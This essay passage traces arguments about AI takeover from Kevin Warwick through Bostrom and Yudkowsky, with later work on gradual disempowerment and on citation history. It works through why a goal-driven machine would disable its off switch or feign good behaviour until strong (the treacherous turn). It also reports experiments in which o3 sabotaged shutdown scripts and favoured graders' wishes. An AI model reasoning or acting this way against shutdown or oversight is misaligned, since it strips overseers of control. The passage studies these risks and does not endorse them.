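The orthogonality thesis supports Warwick's refusal to assume that machines would grow kinder as they grew more intelligent. But it also takes away his reason for expecting them to treat people as farmers treat cattle, since a highly intelligent machine might have no interest in ruling anyone.

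### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Bostrom explains the missing motive with his second thesis, instrumental convergence, which is that some means are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi could use more computers. Building and running them takes matter and energy that people also use, and people might try to stop the machine.

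Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument answers Bishop's question to Warwick about why a robot with no goals of its own would subjugate anyone. The robot does need a goal, but a very wide range of goals would give it a reason to subjugate people.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide audience, Bostrom added what he called the treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals may behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour keeps it running, and then turn on people once it is strong enough to win.

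### The off switch

Warwick and Bostrom both expect machines to resist being switched off, but for different reasons.

Warwick's explanation needs a population of machines. Suppose there are 100, and ten happen to resist being switched off. Each year the owners switch off 30% of the others, try but fail to switch off the ten, and add no new machines. After seven years only about seven of the other ninety are still running, so most of the survivors are resisters, even if none of them understands what a switch is.

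Bostrom's explanation needs only one machine, but that machine has to plan. Give it any goal, and suppose that it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that its owners will switch it off before it finishes, in which case it fails. Its chances of success are then:

- If it leaves the switch alone: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- If it disables the switch: 0.9

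A machine that cares only about its goal will disable the switch, even if it places no value on its own survival.

The calculation assumes that the goal fails if the machine stops. If the owners would replace it with another machine that did the job equally well, switching it off would not set back the goal. Bostrom similarly argues that because software can copy itself, it may not care about any one copy as long as something with the same goal carries on. The calculation also assumes that the machine knows about the switch and has no other aim, such as obeying its owners, that would hold it back.

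Finally, the calculation assumes that disabling the switch carries no risk and always works. Suppose instead that the owners catch the machine with probability *c* and shut it down for good. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − *c*), which is better than 0.63 only if *c* is below 30%. A machine too weak to keep *c* below that level should therefore leave the switch alone and wait, which is a simple case of the treacherous turn. Bostrom's machine might pass every test until it was strong enough to succeed, whereas Warwick's machines would reveal their resistance the first time somebody tried to switch them off.

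### Do most goals really lead to the same means?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. He doesn't find a general tendency to gain resources or to survive, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

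One reply is that nobody will pick a machine's goals at random. Companies train AI systems to complete long tasks, and a machine that is off usually can't complete them. It also has no options left, so Gallow's own third tendency often favours staying on. This reply preserves the off-switch argument for the machines people are likely to build, but makes it less general. The amount of danger then depends on which goals training produces, not just on whether the machine has goals.

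A limited goal may not make a machine safe, because the machine might keep going after reaching it. Bostrom considers one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, since another check would always make it slightly more certain. He grants that the machine would keep checking only if the extra checks didn't interfere with any other goal it had. Even a minor goal of saving electricity could make it stop.

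### What should people do about it?

Warwick's treaty and implants do not directly address the goals of machines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom at first wanted research on those goals to move fast. In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected both regulating AI and giving it up. He did not believe anyone could write an enforceable law that would guarantee a friendly AI. He thought a ban would give the lead to countries and groups that ignored it, while computers would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI in a basement. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

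*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, is a later example of research on goals that deals with the off switch itself. It describes a robot that wants to help its owner but isn't sure what the owner wants. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 60% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. If it goes ahead, it gets 2 points on average, and if it switches itself off, it gets none. But if it proposes the plan and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, it gets 6 on average. The robot therefore has its own reason to keep the switch working. This works only if the owner judges well and the robot cares about what the owner wants, and getting a robot to care about that is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

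Yudkowsky has lost hope that such research will succeed in time. In a 2022 post that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that a superintelligence made by anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their main reason is that developers grow modern AI systems more than they engineer them, and don't understand how the resulting intelligence works. An online supplement to the book, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, predicts that such an AI would probably be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect.

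The two authors therefore want an international halt. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. In the January 2026 debate, according to Mindplex, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

Yudkowsky now favours something like Warwick's treaty, an idea he dismissed in 2001. It has become somewhat more practical because the most advanced AI has turned out to need huge data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than a hacker's basement. The incentives are also different. In Warwick's arms race, the country with the better machines wins the war, so each side has a reason to cheat. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a country that cheats and builds superintelligence dies with everyone else. But that danger will deter only governments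 that believe in it, and less advanced AI would still be worth having in a war.

Yudkowsky is sceptical about Warwick's other remedy, merging with AI. A remark in Bostrom's 2012 paper gives merging some support. Bostrom thought that a machine mind copied from a human one might inherit human motives, and a cyborg would start with human motives too. However, he warned that enhancement could corrupt them, and Warwick himself expected a person's values to change.

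### Competition without a treacherous machine

Some later work on AI risk depends less on the goals of a single superintelligence and more on pressures like those Warwick named: commerce, military rivalry and selection. This similarity is not evidence that Warwick influenced that work.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can happen to non-living things if they vary, traits pass from one generation to the next, and some variants spread better than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that hold back, and he expects this competition to favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

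This removes a weakness in Warwick's survival argument, which seemed to need machines that copy or rewrite themselves, because in Hendrycks's version people do the copying. But people also do much of the selecting, and they can select for friendliness, as they did when they bred dogs to be friendlier than wolves. Customers will not knowingly buy an AI that cheats them, so the argument is most worrying for traits that customers can't see, or that help the customer at someone else's expense.

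*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose power without any hostile machine. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, and even an AI that faithfully serves its owner can contribute to this loss.

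Warwick gave a similar account of commerce and dependence on networks, but he added machines that wanted to rule. Kulveit and colleagues show that people could lose control even if machines have no such desire, which makes their argument easier to defend than Warwick's. The problem they describe is also harder to remedy, because there is no single machine to align or switch off.

### What does training make models want?

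Researchers can now test some of these ideas on real systems. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave identically to one whose only goal is a high score.

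In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell whether a model follows the wishes of its graders or those of OpenAI's leaders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers could then tell whose wishes the model followed by comparing how the two copies behaved.

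The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their response to users and developers changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, the team tested a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. In one test, a late-stage model was asked for a random odd number, was also shown stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

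These results support the basic worry of Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a machine may learn an aim its makers did not intend. The origin of that aim looks a little more like Warwick's account than like the paperclip story, because no programmer wrote the wrong goal into o3. Training kept whatever earned reward, much as selection keeps whatever survives. But wanting to please a grader is different from wanting to survive. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only the second would be an example of instrumental convergence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could plausibly produce several related motives, each with its own risks. A model that cared about being the version its developers kept would come quite close to what Warwick feared.

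A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the off switch more directly. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. One model, o3, sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 when it did.

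Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment with a Gemini model later that year. They found that the model was trying to finish its task, and that it stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. This counts against the kind of will to survive that Warwick described. It fits Bostrom's account better, since the model resisted shutdown to finish its task, but it pursued that goal weakly enough for a clearer instruction to override it.

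## Did later writers on AI risk cite him?

Yudkowsky had heard of Warwick by October 1999. On the 20th, a member of the Extropians mailing list shared Salon's interview with Warwick, and Yudkowsky replied with a comment he had also posted on Salon's forum. He strongly approved of Warwick's "high-tech playfulness" and called it the spirit of "neurohacking". He wrote that something, human or not, would soon be born on this planet, and that being afraid would not help. He added that he would not fear the outcome if everyone could face the creation of transhuman intelligence with Warwick's "sense of enthusiasm".

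Yudkowsky was endorsing an attitude to technology, and he did not mention Warwick's warning that machines would take over. That attitude and the warning don't fit together well. Warwick was by then calling his implant work a race against time, so his enthusiasm for it came partly from fear.

The next morning Fehlinger replied "Hmm..." to the remark about not fearing the outcome and quoted several paragraphs from the 2050 chapter, which describes camps and incinerators. He had bought the book from Amazon's British site. Warwick's takeover argument had reached Yudkowsky's mailing list by 21 October 1999, but there is no sign that it influenced Yudkowsky. He later came to see superintelligence as dangerous for different reasons.

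Yudkowsky was much ruder about de Garis and Bill Joy, who had also warned of disaster. In June 2000 a list member passed on an announcement of a Discovery Channel documentary about de Garis's artilect war, and joked that it was all Joy's fault. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* that April that people should give up some dangerous lines of research, including intelligent robots. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that both men seemed to enjoy "getting in front of television cameras and acting concerned". He saw no sign that they were trying to prevent the disasters they predicted, and thought their remedies were so unrealistic that they seemed chosen for dramatic effect.

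Much of this would apply to Warwick too. He courted publicity, and his treaty was close to what Joy wanted. Yudkowsky may have spared him because Warwick was at least building something, or because Yudkowsky knew him mainly for the implants. It isn't clear from the posts which. Yudkowsky's scorn also looks awkward now that he campaigns for a treaty himself.

### What the later works cite

Bostrom was a doctoral student in London when he wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) in 1997, the year Warwick's *March of the Machines* came out. He notes that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy, and even the survival, of the human species. He adds that it is "a contentious topic" whether suitable programming could guarantee that it would do no harm. He could have cited Warwick here, but he names nobody on either side.

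Bostrom does cite Moravec and de Garis, both for engineering. From Moravec he takes the estimate that a computer needs about 10^14 operations a second to match the brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, about 67 times too slow, or roughly six doublings short. Bostrom therefore expected a fast enough machine between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether speeds doubled every 12 months or every 18. In a 2005 postscript he reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that speed. From de Garis he takes a way to make chips that tolerate faults, which would allow much bigger chips, but he doesn't mention the artilect war.

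Bostrom cites neither Warwick nor de Garis in his 2003 paper, which contains the paperclip example. He cites Vinge for the idea that superintelligence might follow human-level AI within days, and Moravec for the view that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cites Warwick, but only in an endnote about brain implants. The endnote refers to *I, Cyborg*, Warwick's 2002 memoir of his experiments, not to his book about machine takeover. Bostrom was discussing whether people could become superintelligent by connecting their brains to computers, which he thought unpromising.

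Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, gave the clearest acknowledgement of the takeover argument. His *AI risk bibliography draft* lists about 80 works, starting with an 1863 article by Samuel Butler, and includes Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine*. Only a dozen of the works are older than Warwick's. Apart from a few early exceptions, Muehlhauser generally included only works with an extended analysis of AI risk, so he evidently thought Warwick's book contained one. The listing doesn't show that anyone used the book's arguments, however.

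Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people in a wide variety of fields. Much of the survey covers the same ground as Warwick. The proposals they find most promising in the medium term include regulation and merging with machines, which are roughly his two remedies. One of their two main arguments for the danger is that people will rely on AGIs for more and more decisions until the AGIs are very hard to replace. Warwick had said much the same about computer networks.

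Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss an objection to Warwick's third step, the claim that the more intelligent kind dominates the less intelligent. Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of AI, had pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that AGIs could gain power without being much more intelligent than people, because they could copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better. They defend the third step better than Warwick did, because they explain where the power would come from.

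The first half of the survey, which contains all this, does not mention Warwick by name. It does name de Garis, but only for the Cosmist half of his position, the view that human extinction might not matter on a cosmic scale. The survey cites many works only by number, so Warwick may still be in its reference list. Sotala worked at Muehlhauser's institute, where people evidently knew the book.

| Work | Text searched | Warwick | Vinge | Moravec | De Garis |
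|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Main text | Not found in the text searched | Not found in the text searched | Yes, for the brain's computing power | Yes, for fault-tolerant chips |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Whole paper, with references | No | Yes, for a sudden arrival | Yes, for the timing | No |
| *AI risk bibliography draft*, 2012 | Whole list | Yes, for takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Main text, opening half | Name not found in the text searched | Name not found in the text searched | Yes, for computing power and for laws to control AGIs | Yes, for the view that extinction might not matter |

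Four works are too small a sample to show how often the field has cited Warwick. Still, all four mention Moravec, and only one certainly includes Warwick's takeover argument.

### Why did they leave him out?

None of these authors explains the omission, so every explanation is partly a guess. The best-supported one is that Warwick gave other writers little they could use. Bostrom could calculate a date from Moravec's estimate, and if he disagreed with the estimate, he could change it and get a different date. He couldn't do this with Warwick's forecast of 20 to 30 years, because Warwick did not show how he had reached it. Vinge gave other writers a name, the singularity, for an idea they wanted to discuss.

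The same is true of the treaty that Warwick had called urgent. When Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss an international agreement, they turn to a writer called Wilson, who had worked out how one might operate. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate it and might have to suspend it.

Lack of technical detail can't be the whole explanation, though. De Garis's claim about extinction is a value judgement with no technical content, yet Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it. It may have helped that his position was so extreme. Anyone who lists the possible attitudes to human extinction needs an example of somebody who might accept it, and few people have said they would.

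Earlier writers had also made several of Warwick's points:

- In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote that machines would probably soon outstrip people once they began to think, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.
- In 1966 C. Maxwell Cade argued that a nation led by a superior machine would dominate the others. Its rivals would then have to hand control to machines too, or submit. Warwick's arms race works in much the same way.
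- In 1970 I. J. Good explained why it might be impossible to switch off a superintelligent machine. It could recommend who should operate it, and later replace these operators with robots.

These writers came before Warwick, so a writer in 2003 who wanted to credit someone with the first warning would have had no reason to choose him. This may be why others did not cite him, but that is only a guess. One reason to doubt it is that Bostrom cited Vinge, who built on Good and so was not first either.

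Warwick's implants probably also drew attention away from his warning. Yudkowsky praised him for them in 1999, and Bostrom's endnote in *Superintelligence* is about them. Geraci writes that Warwick's hopes for cyborgs set him apart. This is good evidence that writers associated him with implants, but it is much less certain that they would have paid more attention to his takeover argument without them, because the implants also made him famous.

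Poor distribution in the United States is a weaker explanation. The evidence for it is that Fehlinger believed in 1999 that nobody was selling the 1998 edition there. But he had bought a copy online, and the University of Illinois Press published the book in America in 2004. Muehlhauser, who worked in California, listed the London edition. Poor American distribution also can't explain why Bostrom, who was living in London, left Warwick out in 1997.

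### The complaint about the Christmas lectures

Warwick had a poor reputation among British AI researchers. In 2000 the Royal Institution, a scientific charity in London, invited him to give its Christmas lectures for young people, which Channel 4 was to broadcast. The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, Britain's oldest and largest AI society, publicly objected that December.

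Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on behalf of the society's committee. He called Warwick and Roger Penrose "computologers", who exploit computer science to predict the future as astrologers exploit astronomy. He mocked Warwick's first implant, which let computers detect Warwick as he moved about, saying that a badge on his shirt would have done the same job. He also thought the implant trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. His main concern was that the public saw Warwick as a spokesman for AI, although most researchers did not share Warwick's opinions.

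According to Times Higher Education, the committee had considered reporting the Royal Institution to the advertising regulator for calling Warwick an AI expert, but decided against it. It was also considering a "robots won't rule" conference. The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints, and its director of operations, Alan Winter, said a number of them looked remarkably similar. He defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator, and said a certain part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin".

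Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite people about science. That is a fair defence of the lectures, and Colton himself had thought Warwick probably wouldn't tell the children that robots would enslave them. But the reply doesn't address the charge that Warwick misrepresented his field.

Colton did not explain why the takeover forecast was wrong. He wrote that the society avoided long-term predictions about AI, partly to discourage people like Warwick. That is a reasonable policy for a learned society, but it isn't an argument that machines will stay under control. He also gave no survey or other evidence of what most researchers believed. However, Humphrys had attacked Warwick's timing earlier that year, which suggests that the committee was not alone.

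This reputation may have put off later writers on AI risk, but that is a guess. Bostrom and the Singularity Institute wanted academics to take a strange subject seriously, so they had a reason to avoid a man whom AI researchers accused of stunts. But the later writers cited Moravec and de Garis, whose forecasts were at least as wild as Warwick's. They also did not usually defer to mainstream opinion. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, but most of their survey is about how to respond to that threat. The committee's policy on long-term predictions would have prevented Bostrom from publishing *How Long Before Superintelligence?*
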